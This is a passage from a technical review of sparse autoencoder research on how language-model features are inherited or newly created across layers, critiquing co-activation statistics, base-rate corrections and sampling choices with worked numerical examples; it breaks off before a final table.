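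Laptev and colleagues divide the model into three approximate bands. In layers 0 to 5 the shares are unsettled, which they suggest may reflect a disordered early stage of processing that stabilises by about layer 5. The shares are fairly steady in layers 6 to 15. In layers 16 to 25 the share of "From RES" starts to rise, while "From MLP" rises briefly around layer 18 and then declines. They take this to mean that later layers create fewer new features and mostly pass on those they receive.

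That is plausible, but the groups are exclusive, which makes trends in any one of them hard to interpret. An activation counts as "From MLP" only if its stream match is silent. Suppose the MLP match is active 30 percent of the time at two layers, while the stream match is active 50 percent of the time at the earlier layer and 80 percent at the later one. If the two matches fire independently and attention plays no part, the shares are:

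| Group | Earlier layer | Later layer |
|---|---|---|
| From RES | 35% | 56% |
| From MLP | 15% | 6% |
| From RES & MLP | 15% | 24% |
| From nowhere | 35% | 14% |

In this invented case, "From MLP" falls by more than half because the stream match fires more often, while the MLP match is active as often as before. If the stream match was often silent at the earlier layer because the feature was absent, then the later layer does create less. If it was silent because the matching had picked the wrong feature, only the matching has improved. The total for all groups with an active MLP match, which stays at 30 percent here, would better show whether the MLP had become less involved.

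The dictionaries may also partly explain the first band. In the Gemma Scope set that Balagansky and colleagues used for SAE Match, L0 varied much more in these early layers than in later ones. A match is more likely to be active in a dictionary where more features are active, so this variation would produce uneven shares in the same layers where Laptev and colleagues found them. This explanation assumes that both groups used the same or similar dictionaries.

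The four datasets gave different results mainly in the later layers. Laptev and colleagues point out that the Python dataset contains the least natural language and TinyStories the simplest. This pattern makes sense if later features are more specialised, but it also means that the size of the late-layer trend depends on the text.

### Do active matches have higher cosines?

The experiment was originally a check on the three similarity scores s(R), s(M) and s(A). If a high cosine indicates a real connection, targets whose MLP match is active should tend to have a higher s(M) than targets whose MLP match is inactive, and the same should hold for the other two sites.

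Laptev and colleagues tested this with the Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks the values from two groups together to check whether one group's values tend to rank higher. They compared every pair of groups on each score, separately for each layer and dataset, and calculated the share of tests with p < 0.001. With 26 layers and four datasets, each pair has up to 104 tests per score.

The "From MLP" and "From MLP & ATT" groups differ only in whether the attention match is active, and s(A) differed significantly between them in 100 percent of the tests, which is the pattern Laptev and colleagues were looking for. But s(M) also differed in 72 percent and s(R) in 67 percent, although the MLP match is active in both groups and the stream match is inactive in both. They describe groups as indistinguishable on a score when the corresponding match is active in both or inactive in both, but these percentages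 don't support so strong a statement.

Significance tests are also easy to pass here, because with many observations even a tiny difference gives a very small p-value. A feature's three scores depend only on the SAEs' weights, so they are the same every time the feature fires. If each activation counts as a separate observation, a feature that fires on a hundred sampled tokens contributes the same three scores a hundred times, and the test treats these repeats as independent evidence.

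The plots, which sample 350 features per layer, are more persuasive. Targets in "From RES" and "From MLP" lie in visibly different regions, and targets with a high s(M) and a low s(R) tend to have an active MLP match and an inactive stream match. So the cosine helps predict which matches will be active. This doesn't show that the matches are correct, because the scores and the groups both rely on the same best match, and a wrong match would affect both.

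### Attention and the Llama Scope replication

Laptev and colleagues repeated the classification on Llama-3.1-8B with Llama Scope. The eight groups were much closer in size, and groups with an active attention match were far more common. The scores also separated the groups slightly less well, which the researchers suggest may be due to the model's architecture or to Llama Scope's use of TopK during training.

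Llama's depth pattern was similar to Gemma's. Its bands were layers 0 to 8, 9 to 16 and 17 to 31, and "From RES" again rose in the later layers. Laptev and colleagues connect the bands to earlier work on single neurons, in which Gurnee and others found that the first 20 percent of a model's layers, the next 40 percent and the last 40 percent differed in how far neurons respond to only one thing. Gemma's bands fit this division well, at 23, 38 and 38 percent of its layers, while Llama's fit less well, at 28, 25 and 47 percent. The two models most clearly share the rise of "From RES" towards the end.

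Laptev and colleagues give two explanations for the scarcity of attention groups in Gemma. In their main discussion, they say it could come from how they trained their attention SAEs, but that a slightly similar pattern across Llama's layers points to a property of both models. In the appendix, they say the training is the most probable cause, because the overall Llama Scope distribution looks so different, and that they expect the Llama Scope shares to be more accurate.

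The appendix's explanation is better supported, because a general scarcity of attention sources should have appeared in Llama too. A weak attention SAE would also affect the groups that don't include attention. If it misses a source, an activation that belongs in "From RES & ATT" is counted in "From RES", and one that belongs in "From ATT" is counted in "From nowhere". Some of the activations in Gemma's large "From nowhere" group could therefore belong in "From ATT".

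This comparison can't settle the question, because both the language model and the SAEs changed. Cho and colleagues found that statistics based on activations can depend heavily on the SAE suite. When they identified single-word features by the words that activated each feature most, they found them 46 times as common in Gemma Scope's dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B as in Llama Scope's. They attribute the near absence in Llama Scope to its switch from TopK to JumpReLU after training, which alters the activations. When they searched by decoder direction instead, they identified 2,872 such features in Llama Scope, and every one fired on its expected word at least once. A count of active matches could be sensitive to the same switch. A cleaner test would be to train several attention SAEs of different quality on Gemma 2 2B and repeat the count with each.

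### What "From nowhere" means

Every active feature has a cause somewhere in the model, so "From nowhere" means only that the three features chosen as best matches were all inactive. To explain the size of this group, Laptev and colleagues suggest that some features may fire sporadically and that the matching may be wrong. In discussing their removal experiments, they add that a feature may depend on other tokens through attention, or on other features, sublayers and layers that a single match at each site leaves out.

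A threshold could explain sporadic firing. If a target's score usually sits just below its threshold, small contributions from many unrelated features can occasionally push it over, even when no single predecessor is active. These activations should mostly be weak, so comparing the targets' activation strength across the eight groups would help show how common they are.

A matching error can occur when a feature has more than one possible source in the earlier residual stream. Suppose the earlier dictionary has one feature for physics in news articles and another for physics in textbooks, with cosine similarities of 0.75 and 0.70 to a general physics feature after the layer. On a textbook page, the textbook feature and the general feature are active, but the news feature, which is the best match, is not. If the MLP and attention matches are also inactive, the activation is classified as "From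 nowhere", even though the textbook feature was active in the earlier stream.

Laptev and colleagues have evidence that this kind of error is common. For their removal experiments, they took 13,106 active features from layers 6, 12 and 18, using FineWeb text, and compared several ways of choosing a match. One method counted a site as active if any of its five most similar features was active. This method found many more active predecessors than taking the single best match, and it assigned many more features to combined groups, especially "From RES & MLP". The size of the groups therefore depends heavily on how many candidates are considered at each site.

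Some of the additional predecessors will be active only by chance. An unrelated feature that is active on 2 percent of tokens has a 2 percent chance of being active alongside the target, but the chance that at least one of five such features is active is nearly 10 percent. Neither count gives the true share of activations without a source, because checking one candidate misses real sources and checking five includes false ones.

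The earlier SAE may also have missed a source that was in the residual stream, either because the source was part of the reconstruction error or because its feature's threshold was too high.

The balance between these causes probably changes with depth. Cho and colleagues found few close matches at the start of Gemma 2 2B and many in later layers. A lack of similar directions could therefore explain many of the early "From nowhere" cases. It could explain few of the late ones, because a similar feature usually exists there and must have been silent. The comparison is rough because Cho and colleagues used a low cut-off and matched features forward, not backward.

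### When an active match is not the source

The other seven groups have the opposite problem, because an active match need not have contributed to the target. How much a predecessor adds to the target's score depends on its activation and on how well its decoder direction fits the target's encoder direction:

contribution = activation × (e · d)

Suppose e · d, the dot product of the target's encoder direction e and the predecessor's decoder direction d, is 0.8 for both the stream match and the MLP match. If their activations are 5.0 and 0.5, they contribute 4.0 and 0.4. With a threshold of 2.0, the target would have fired without the MLP match, but the activation is still counted as "From RES & MLP", just as it would be if the two contributions were equal. Many activations that look reworked may therefore be mostly inherited from the stream, with a small addition from the MLP.

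A more serious mistake is that a poor match can make an inherited feature look newly created. If the best match is an unrelated feature that fires on many tokens, it will often be active with the target. When the matching picks the wrong stream feature for an inherited feature, and that match is inactive while an unrelated MLP match is active, the activation counts as "From MLP". Even a layer that created no features would therefore show some "From MLP" activations, and their number would grow with the share of inactive stream matches and with how often the MLP matches fire by chance.

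Requiring a minimum cosine would remove the least plausible matches. It would also enlarge the "From nowhere" category, because some activations now attributed to a poor match would lose their only source. It would also exclude real sources with low cosines, possibly many of them.

### Later evidence from other models

The eight-group count seems not to have been repeated in published work on models other than Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* studies a very different kind of transformer and compares only weights. It reports that 98.2 percent of layer 0 features lasted for three layers or fewer, and concludes that the model rebuilds its biological content at every layer. The objection to "From nowhere" applies here too, because a feature without a close match in the next dictionary may have continued in a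 form that the next SAE divides up differently.

The closest later work on language models is by Droste and colleagues, who tested whether influential sources have similar directions. They studied combinations of three features at layer 8 of Pythia-160M: one in the earlier stream, one in the MLP output and a target after the layer. On tokens where both the stream and MLP features were active, they removed the MLP feature's contribution and measured how the target's average activation changed. They called a change of at least two of the target's standard deviations a strong effect.

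Of the 262,735 combinations tested, 38,125 (14.5 percent) had a strong effect. Among combinations whose MLP feature had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the target, 70 percent had a strong effect, so a close MLP match is a good guide to a real influence. But these close matches accounted for only 2,254 of the strong effects. In 88 percent of the combinations with a strong effect, neither the stream feature nor the MLP feature had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the target, and in 62 percent neither reached 0.4.

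These percentages overstate how many sources a search for the best match would miss. The best match can have a cosine below 0.4, and Laptev and colleagues would still have counted it. Droste and colleagues also counted changes in either direction. If removing an MLP feature makes the target stronger, the feature was suppressing the target and can't be its source. Such a feature probably has a low or negative cosine. The same MLP feature and target can also appear in several combinations with different stream features.

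A smaller check on Gemma 3 4B gave a milder result. Droste and colleagues tested only their 30,000 highest-ranked combinations at layer 22, using Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, and found strong effects in 12,139. In 54 percent of these, neither cosine reached 0.7, and in 19 percent neither reached 0.4. The two experiments differ in model, layer, type of SAE and selection of combinations, so the reason for the difference in results is unclear. Even the milder result suggests that some MLP features strongly affect a target they barely resemble. If such a feature is the real source and the best MLP match is inactive, the eight-group count would miss the MLP's role and assign the activation to "From RES" or "From nowhere".

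## When does firing together show a connection?

The eight-group count treats a match as a source whenever it is active on the same token as the target, however often it fires elsewhere. But a feature that fires on a third of all tokens will be active for about a third of any target's activations even if the two are unrelated. Judging whether co-activation is evidence of a connection therefore requires knowing how often two unrelated features with the same firing rates would fire together.

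### Measures of co-activation

Suppose a researcher runs a model on N tokens. The predecessor is active on n_p of them, the target on n_t, and both on n_both. Five common measures need only these counts:

necessity = n_both / n_t

sufficiency = n_both / n_p

Jaccard similarity = n_both / (n_p + n_t − n_both)

lift = necessity / (n_p / N)

PMI = log₂(lift)

Necessity is how often the predecessor fires when the target does, and sufficiency is how often the target fires when the predecessor does. Neither term implies causation here. Jaccard similarity is the number of tokens where both features fire divided by the number where at least one does, so it is high only when the two fire on nearly the same tokens. Lift is necessity divided by the predecessor's overall firing rate. It equals 1 if the features fire independently and is higher if they fire together more often than they would by chance.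 Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the base-2 logarithm of lift, so it is 0 when the features fire independently and rises by 1 each time lift doubles.

Pearson correlation also uses the strength of the activations. It ranges from −1 to 1, and reaches 1 when the two activations rise and fall exactly in step. Multiplying all of one feature's activations by a positive constant doesn't change the correlation. This helps because the residual stream's vectors get longer from layer to layer.

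The table shows these measures for an invented target that fires on 1,000 out of a million tokens. For simplicity, the Pearson column treats each feature as either on or off.

| Predecessor | Tokens active | Active with target | Necessity | Sufficiency | Jaccard | Pearson | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| common | 300,000 | 300 | 0.30 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 | 1 |
| rare | 1,000 | 300 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 300 |
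| broader | 20,000 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 50 |
| near-copy | 1,000 | 980 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 980 |

The common and rare predecessors each accompany 30 percent of the target's activations, so they have the same necessity. But the common one is active on 30 percent of all tokens, so its lift is 1, meaning it accompanies the target as often as chance would predict. The rare one is active on 0.1 percent of all tokens, so its lift is 300.

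Lift can also mislead by itself. The broader predecessor is active every time the target fires, but its lift is only 50, the highest value possible for a feature that fires on 2 percent of tokens. A claim about a feature's origin needs both lift, which shows whether two features fire together more than chance predicts, and necessity, which shows how much of the target's firing the predecessor could account for.

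### Correcting for the base rate

The share of activations with an active MLP match, which Laptev and colleagues report, is an average of necessity over all targets, weighted by how often each one fires. It therefore includes chance co-activation. Suppose one target's MLP match is active on 40 percent of the target's tokens and on 25 percent of all tokens. If the match is the real source on a share s of the target's tokens, and fires at its usual rate on the rest, then

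0.40 = s + (1 − s) × 0.25

This gives s = 0.20, so half of the apparent MLP involvement would be due to chance.

For most features the correction is tiny, because with about 70 of some 16,000 features active on each token, the average feature fires on only 0.4 percent of tokens. The correction matters more for the few features that fire often, because they make up most of the count and probably resemble predecessors that also fire often.

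A shuffled baseline would measure the chance component directly by checking, for each activation of the target, whether its match is active on another token chosen at random. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses a similar comparison to study how features persist through a document. It measures how often a feature is active in two adjacent chunks of one document, then subtracts the rate for chunks of matching length from different documents. For tracing origins, shuffling tokens within a document would be stricter because it keeps the topic the same, so two features wouldn't count as connected merely because they respond to the same subject.

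A frequency-matched baseline would replace each match with a random feature that fires about equally often, then repeat the eight-group count. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared a new type of SAE with a standard one, looking for features whose activations had no counterpart in the standard dictionary. A baseline matched for firing rate explained a substantial part of the apparent novelty. The apparently novel features typically fired on about 1 percent of tokens, and the shared ones on 2.5 percent or more.

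Without a baseline, even very high overlap can be meaningless. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, removed features from the single-cell transformer Geneformer and recorded which later features changed. Between 91 and 95 percent of the affected features also had a PMI link to the earlier layer, and Kendiukhov concludes that the two methods validate each other. But nearly all features had such a link. An earlier study of the same model, *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, gives the number of features in use at each layer, which makes it possible to work out the base rate:

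| Layers compared | Affected features with a PMI link | All features with a PMI link |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 5 | 90.6% | 89.6% |
| 5 and 11 | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| 11 and 17 | 91.7% | 91.8% |

The lift is about 1 in every row, so the overlap gives no evidence that PMI finds causal links.

PMI links are so widespread partly because each feature has thousands of possible partners. In the earlier study, 97 to 99.8 percent of Geneformer's features had a PMI above 3 (a lift above 8) with at least one feature in a later layer. Rare features can reach that level by chance. If two features each fire on 50 of the sample's 500,000 positions, firing together just once gives them a lift of 200. Measures that correct for base rates therefore also need a minimum number of co-activations, which requires a large enough sample of tokens.

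### Appearing and disappearing features in GPT-2 small

Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) ran the main early study of co-activation across layers, *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, using the res-jb dictionaries for GPT-2 small. They computed Pearson correlation, Jaccard similarity, necessity and sufficiency for each of the more than 6 billion pairs of features in adjacent dictionaries, using 10 million tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection. They also tried decoder cosines, which Laptev and colleagues later favoured, but the early results did not look promising.

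Balcells and colleagues count a feature as passed through if its Pearson correlation with some feature in the next dictionary is at least 0.95. A feature with no such match in the next dictionary "disappears", and one with no such match in the previous dictionary "appears". More than half of the features appeared or disappeared at each layer, and about 80 percent did in late layers. The researchers suggest that earlier layers may build up features for later use, after which the model drops them. Some features lasted, including one about panic that continued through the first six dictionaries, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 at each step.

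These shares don't separate attention from the MLP, because res-jb covers only the residual stream. The next dictionary could also have missed a feature that was still in the stream, although Balcells and colleagues found no sign of the missing features in its reconstruction error.

The 0.95 cut-off came from a binary search. Starting at 0.5, an experimenter read GPT-3.5's explanations for random pairs of features with correlations near the current value and judged whether the two features in each pair meant the same thing. The experimenter then raised or lowered the value and repeated the process until the range was narrow.

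This method relies on explanations that Balcells and colleagues themselves found unreliable. One feature responds to the words "pad" and "pads", but its explanation mentions padding or cushioning. The explanation of its partner in the next dictionary is about objects with flat surfaces. The two features have a correlation of 0.99, so they are almost certainly the same. When poor explanations make identical features look different, the search sets the cut-off too high, and too many features seem to appear and disappear.

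The shares depend heavily on the cut-off. At a cut-off of 1, almost no features pass through. Lower values give each feature more partners, and at 0.2 or below many features have more than ten. The figures of one half and 80 percent apply only to a cut-off of 0.95.

The 0.95 cut-off is a demanding standard for inheritance, because it requires one feature's activation to predict about 90 percent (0.95 squared) of the variation in the other's. If a target feature was clearly present before the layer, but the layer adds an independent contribution that accounts for 15 percent of the variation in its activation, the correlation is 0.92 and the target counts as new. The features counted as new therefore include some that the layer modified as well as those it created.

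They also include features that have become more specific. If a feature for a word splits evenly into two later features for different uses of the word, each has a correlation of only about 0.71 with the original. The original disappears and two new features appear. Balcells and colleagues found cases of specialisation. In one, an early feature responds to "evidence" in court cases, economics and scientific data, and a related later one responds mainly to evidence in court.

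This helps explain an apparent conflict with Laptev and colleagues, who concluded that late layers mostly pass features on. They count any active match, however loosely the two activations are related. The models and dictionaries also differ, but the choice of measure matters even within GPT-2 small. There, Cho and colleagues used a looser cosine test and matched most features in the second dictionary to a feature in the third.

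### When does a feature count as active?

Necessity, sufficiency and Jaccard similarity, unlike Pearson correlation, require deciding whether a feature is active. Maximum activations vary widely between features, so each needs its own cut-off. Balcells and colleagues counted a feature as active when it reached at least 20 percent of its own maximum over 17.5 million tokens.

This rule removes weak firing, but it can hide a real source. Suppose a predecessor's maximum activation is 40 and a target's is 20, so their thresholds are 8 and 4. On a token where both have an activation of 6, the target counts as active and the predecessor does not, so the target seems to have fired without its source. The thresholds also depend on each feature's single strongest activation in the sample, so one unusual token can change a feature's necessity and sufficiency.

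Other studies use much lower thresholds. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, counts a feature as firing if its activation is above one millionth. Duan used co-activation and other statistics to predict the side effects of steering a model by adding a feature's direction to the residual stream. Together these statistics predicted side effects better than firing frequency alone, though the advantage was weaker in Gemma 2 2B.

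Some SAEs keep only the highest scores across a whole batch, so whether a feature fires on one token depends on the other tokens in the batch. Before counting co-activations, *MetaSAEs* (2026) therefore uses 5 million tokens to set a fixed threshold at which each feature fires about as often as it does under the batch rule.

### AND and OR patterns

Necessity and sufficiency can be evidence of how a layer combines features. If two predecessors each have a necessity of 0.999 for the same target, both are active on at least 99.8 percent of the target's tokens, which resembles a logical AND. Balcells and colleagues found such a pattern between the second and third dictionaries. One predecessor responds to locations and countries in the Baltic region, and the other responds to place names, especially Estonia, and to people connected with legal matters. The target responds to mentions of Estonia.

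High sufficiency suggests an OR, because the target fires whenever either predecessor does. In one example, one predecessor responds to organisations with "Life" in their names, and another responds to terms such as "MetLife Stadium" and "Half-Life". The target responds to "Life" in general.

These scores test only half of each pattern. In a true AND, the target must also fire whenever both predecessors do, but the necessity scores would be just as high if both predecessors also fired on "Latvia" and the target didn't. In a true OR, the target must fire only when at least one predecessor does, but high sufficiency doesn't rule out other triggers. The same activation data could be used to check how often the target fires when both predecessors are active, for an AND, and how often at least one predecessor is active when the target fires, for an OR.

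### Common causes

Even a perfect AND pattern would not show that the predecessors produced the target. All three Estonia features might respond to the word "Estonia". The word's embedding is in the residual stream from the start, so an MLP could detect it there and write the target's direction without using either predecessor. The co-activation counts would be the same as if the MLP had combined the two predecessors. Balcells and colleagues acknowledge that correlated features could fire through unrelated mechanisms, but they think it more plausible that the earlier feature usually causes the later one to fire. Their removal experiments gave this some support.

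Features with a common cause fire together more often than chance predicts, so correcting for base rates does not solve the problem. Position in the text can be such a cause. Suppose two features fire only in the first 40 tokens of each 128-token passage, each on a random 20 percent of those tokens. They have no other connection, but their lift is 128/40, or 3.2.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) describes such a feature in an SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. It fires on 6 to 38 percent of tokens in the first 40 positions and almost never later. When the researchers applied the same SAE to layer 6, the feature fired on every early token. Other features that fire only at early positions then seemed to depend on it, since it was always active when they were. At layer 8, those features fired mostly while it was inactive, so their apparent dependence at layer 6 came from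 their shared early positions.

Researchers can test for a suspected common cause by holding it constant. For position, they can calculate lift separately at each position. For the Estonia features, they can check whether the target is stronger when the Baltic feature is stronger, using only occurrences of the word "Estonia". If it is, the word alone can't explain the connection, although something else in the context might. If neither feature's strength varies across those occurrences, only an intervention can separate the explanations.

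### Corrected measures in later work

Later studies of language models handle base rates in different ways. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, removed features that fire on more than 1 percent of tokens. They linked the remaining features in adjacent layers of Gemma 2 2B when their activations had a Pearson correlation above 0.9 across the tokens of a single prompt. This produced groups of features for particular countries and for relations such as "capital city". When the researchers suppressed one country's group and boosted another's, the model gave the answer for the second country in 96 percent of cases.

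The groups clearly influence the model's answers, but this doesn't show that the earlier features in a group activate the later ones. If two features both fire only on the word "China" in a short prompt, their correlation is 1 whether or not one activates the other. Common causes are therefore especially hard to rule out within a single prompt.

Droste and colleagues build a correction into their ranking of combinations. For a stream feature, an MLP feature and a target with activation z, they calculate

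score = (E[z | both] − E[z | stream] − E[z | MLP] + E[z]) / standard deviation of z

where E[z | both] is the target's average activation when both features are active, and the other terms are its averages when the stream feature is active, when the MLP feature is active, and over all tokens. Suppose these averages are 2.0, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the standard deviation is 0.4. The score is then 3. If the two features' effects simply added up, the average with both active would be 0.8 and the score would be 0. Common features therefore gain no advantage from often being active together.

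The score measures interaction, so it can miss simpler origins. If the target depends only on the MLP feature or only on the stream feature, the terms cancel and the score is 0. A high score also does not prove a strong effect, since only about 40 percent of the top-ranked combinations in Gemma 3 4B had one.

Co-activation can also help researchers filter out misleading connections in a model's weights. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* cites the earlier finding that many pairs of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, are connected through the weights but never fire together over millions of tokens. In the paper's own experiments on a one-layer transformer, the largest direct weight from the token "IN" favours "utions" as the next token, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. The likely reason is superposition, since the model has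 to fit many connections into a small residual stream.

When looking for a target feature's source, it makes sense to discard features that never fire with the target, because a predecessor can't activate the target on tokens where the predecessor is inactive. But this filter also discards features that suppress the target. A feature that always turns the target off has a lift of 0 with it, even though it strongly affects when the target fires.

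## How do the choice of tokens, texts and features change the estimates?

Estimates of how often features are inherited or created depend on how many tokens researchers sample, which texts they choose, and whether they count every activation or each feature once. Two studies of the same model with the same dictionaries could therefore report very different estimates without either making a mistake.

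### How many tokens are enough?

Most features fire rarely, and most pairs of features fire together even more rarely. If two unrelated features each fire on 0.1 percent of tokens, they fire together by chance about twice in 2 million tokens and ten times in 10 million. Balcells and colleagues tested how much text their co-activation measures needed by taking samples of 500,000 to 20 million tokens. In each sample, they counted the pairs of features from dictionaries for adjacent layers of GPT-2 small that fired together ten times or fewer, which they considered too few for a reliable correlation. Between layers 4 and 5, at least 96 percent of pairs fired together this rarely in 2 million tokens, compared with 86 percent in 10 million.

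Most pairs are unrelated and should hardly ever fire together, so a high percentage isn't a problem in itself. The problem is rare features that do have a source. In a sample of 10 million tokens, a feature that fires once per million tokens would fire together with even a perfect source only about ten times.

Balcells and colleagues chose a sample of 10 million tokens after comparing it with one of 100 million. The correlations differed by only 0.00019 on average, and the sets of pairs that never fired together were largely the same (97.7 percent). However, most pairs have correlations near zero in both samples, so the average could hide large changes in the few strong correlations. If one pair in 100,000 had a strong correlation, and all of these strong correlations changed by 0.1, they would add only 0.000001 to the average change.

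A more useful check would count the features that cross the 0.95 cut-off between "passed through" and "new" as the sample grows. A single token can change how a rare feature is classified. For example, a target might fire on ten tokens, and its predecessor on nine of them and nowhere else. If activations are treated as on or off, the correlation is almost exactly 9/√(9 × 10), or 0.949, so the target counts as new. If the predecessor had also fired on the tenth token, the correlation would have been 1.

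The eight-group shares from Laptev and colleagues come from a much smaller sample of 5,000 tokens. The table shows how often features with different firing rates would appear in that sample if the tokens were independent.

| Firing rate | Expected activations in 5,000 tokens | Chance of appearing at least once | Expected activations in 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50 | almost 100% | 100,000 |
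| 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 99% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | 39% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.05 | 5% | 100 |

Features concentrated in a few texts are slightly less likely to appear. If a feature fires on 10 percent of the tokens in one text out of a thousand, its overall rate is still 1 in 10,000, but its chance of appearing falls from 39 to 34 percent.

A sample this small can still give a reasonable average over all activations, because with about 70 active features per token it contains about 350,000 activations at each layer. But it provides almost no information about individual rare features, and little about rare features as a group.

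Larger studies also leave some features out. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tested whether features fire on texts similar to their known examples, but included only features with at least 15 activations in 2 million tokens. The researchers acknowledge that this favours common features. Droste and colleagues used 20 million tokens to rank their combinations, but stored only the 64 strongest of the 100 features active on each token. A source that was usually weak could therefore be excluded before the ranking.

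### Counting activations or counting features

Suppose a dictionary has 1,000 features. Ten are inherited, and each fires on 10 percent of tokens. The layer creates the other 990, and each of those fires on 0.1 percent of tokens. On average, a token then has 1 active inherited feature and 0.99 active created ones. Inherited features therefore supply about 50 percent of the activations but make up 1 percent of the dictionary. A researcher could correctly report either figure as the inherited share.

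In real dictionaries, some features also fire far more often than others. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied "dense" features, which fire on more than 10 percent of tokens, in Gemma Scope's dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. After layer 25, 21 dense features promote or suppress next tokens that begin with a particular letter. These are 20 percent of the dense features at that layer, so there are about 100 dense features in all, or 0.6 percent of a dictionary of some 16,000. Since each fires on at least a tenth of tokens, together they account for at least ten activations per token. If about 70 features are active on a typical token, that is at least a seventh of all activations.

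Similarly, *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that firing rates tend towards a Zipf distribution, the pattern in which a few words are very common and most are rare. *Visual Words Meet BM25* (2026) reports a comparable pattern for an image model. Across seven datasets, about 0.8 percent of the features in use fired in more than half of the images. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), an artificial dataset for testing SAEs, imitates this skew with firing probabilities from 0.4 down to 0.0005. A count of activations therefore gives the most common feature 800 times the weight of the rarest.

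The main published shares use different units:

| Published share | What counts once |
|---|---|
| Eight origin groups (Laptev and colleagues) | each activation of a feature on a token |
| Features that appear or disappear (Balcells and colleagues) | each feature |
| Features without a close match in the next dictionary (Cho and colleagues) | each feature |
| Strong effects (Droste and colleagues) | each combination of three features |

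The difference in units may be another reason why Balcells and colleagues found much more turnover in late layers than Laptev and colleagues did. If 20 percent of a layer's features are inherited and these fire on average more than four times as often as the others, they account for most of the layer's activations. The same layer could then show high turnover when features are counted and low turnover when activations are counted, even if the two studies had defined a match equally strictly.

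Inherited features might well fire more often in the middle of the model. Sun and colleagues compared the directions covered by each layer's densest features, those that fire on more than 20 percent of tokens. These directions remained similar from layer 10 to layer 22, so counting activations there gives extra weight to content that persists across layers. The effect could reverse at the end of the model, because the directions change sharply in the last few layers and the letter features become dense only at the final one. If the final layer creates some of the letter features, counting activations gives those features far more weight than counting features would.

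Dense features might also help explain the unstable shares that Laptev and colleagues found in layers 0 to 5. Sun and colleagues saw brief jumps in the number of moderately dense features in layers 0 to 4, which they attribute to variation in SAE training. A few extra features that fire on 5 or 10 percent of tokens could noticeably change a layer's activation shares but hardly affect a count of its features.

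Counting activations suits the question of where the content of a typical token comes from, and counting features suits the question of how much of a layer's dictionary is new.

### The same feature on different tokens

Laptev and colleagues found that features move between groups depending on the text and the token, whereas a count of features assumes that each has one origin. For example, features in the "From ATT" group also appear in "From RES & ATT" with a probability of 0.45. Features also often moved into "From nowhere", which they interpret as a sign of that group's randomness. They recommend estimating the most probable groups for every feature.

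Some of these changes probably reflect real differences in what the model does. Attention in the current layer may introduce a feature on one word, and that activation belongs in "From ATT". On another word, an earlier layer may have already introduced the feature, so the current layer's attention only strengthens it and the activation belongs in "From RES & ATT".

Other changes in a target's group may come from the activation threshold. If the stream match has a threshold of 1.2 and its pre-activation is 1.1 on one token and 1.3 on the next, it fires only on the second. The target then changes groups even though the model did nearly the same thing on both tokens. Recording the match's pre-activation, as well as whether it fired, would separate these near misses from cases where the match was clearly absent.

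The probability of 0.45 may also depend on the sample size. A feature that fires only once in the sample can appear in only one group, so a larger sample would probably reveal more features with several origins. A distribution for each feature, such as 60 percent "From ATT" and 40 percent "From RES & ATT", would be more informative, but estimating it takes many activations. With five independent activations, the margin of error on a share of 60 percent is roughly 43 percentage points, and with 100 it is about 10. For a feature that fires on one token in 10,000, collecting 100 activations takes about a million tokens.

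Some features may represent different things in different texts. Sun and colleagues describe two features after layer 12 with nearly opposite directions. In one text, the features seem to separate facts about casinos from a search for a buyer, and in another, healthcare from a press conference. The researchers steered the model towards each feature and asked a language model to judge which feature's examples the resulting text resembled. The judge was unsure in 4 percent of cases when the examples came from the same context, and in 71 percent when they came from other contexts.

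Sun and colleagues can't rule out that the two features represent some general property that is hard to recognise. But if the features' meaning depends on context, a predecessor that makes sense in one text could be irrelevant in another.

### Which texts to use

Laptev and colleagues sampled their four datasets equally, so an average over them gives Python code as much weight as ordinary web text. The datasets gave different results in later layers, so a different mixture would change the late-layer shares. For example, if inherited activations made up 60 percent on web pages and 40 percent on code, an equal mixture of the two would give 50 percent, which matches neither dataset. Separate results for each dataset let readers choose their own weights.

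Passage length also affects the estimates. Balcells and colleagues used passages of 128 tokens, in which a feature that depends on something several hundred tokens earlier can't fire as it normally would. Only attention can bring in information from earlier tokens, so in a study of the sublayers, short passages would tend to understate attention's role. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* has a related limitation. It kept only features that still fired on shortened text, and notes that this may favour simpler features that don't need a long context.

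Short passages also contain a larger share of early positions. In Gemma 2 2B, Sun and colleagues found features throughout the model that track distance from the start of the text. Features that track position within a sentence or paragraph were most common before layer 10. A sample drawn from the beginnings of texts will therefore give different firing rates from one drawn evenly from long documents.

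Unusual text can activate features that have little to do with its content. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) added typing errors to GPT-2's input and found that more spurious features became active in the residual stream at layer 6 as the share of misspelled words rose. Some of these activations might have no active match, and an eight-group count would then place them in "From nowhere". Text with many errors could therefore enlarge that group even if the model and the matching method stayed the same.

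### One match or five

When Laptev and colleagues accepted any of the five most similar features at each site, instead of only the best match, the combined groups grew considerably. Simple multiplication can produce such an increase. Suppose the best stream match is active on 50 percent of a target's activations and the best MLP match on 30 percent. Accepting any of five raises these figures to 75 and 55 percent. If the two sites are independent and attention plays no part, the groups change as follows:

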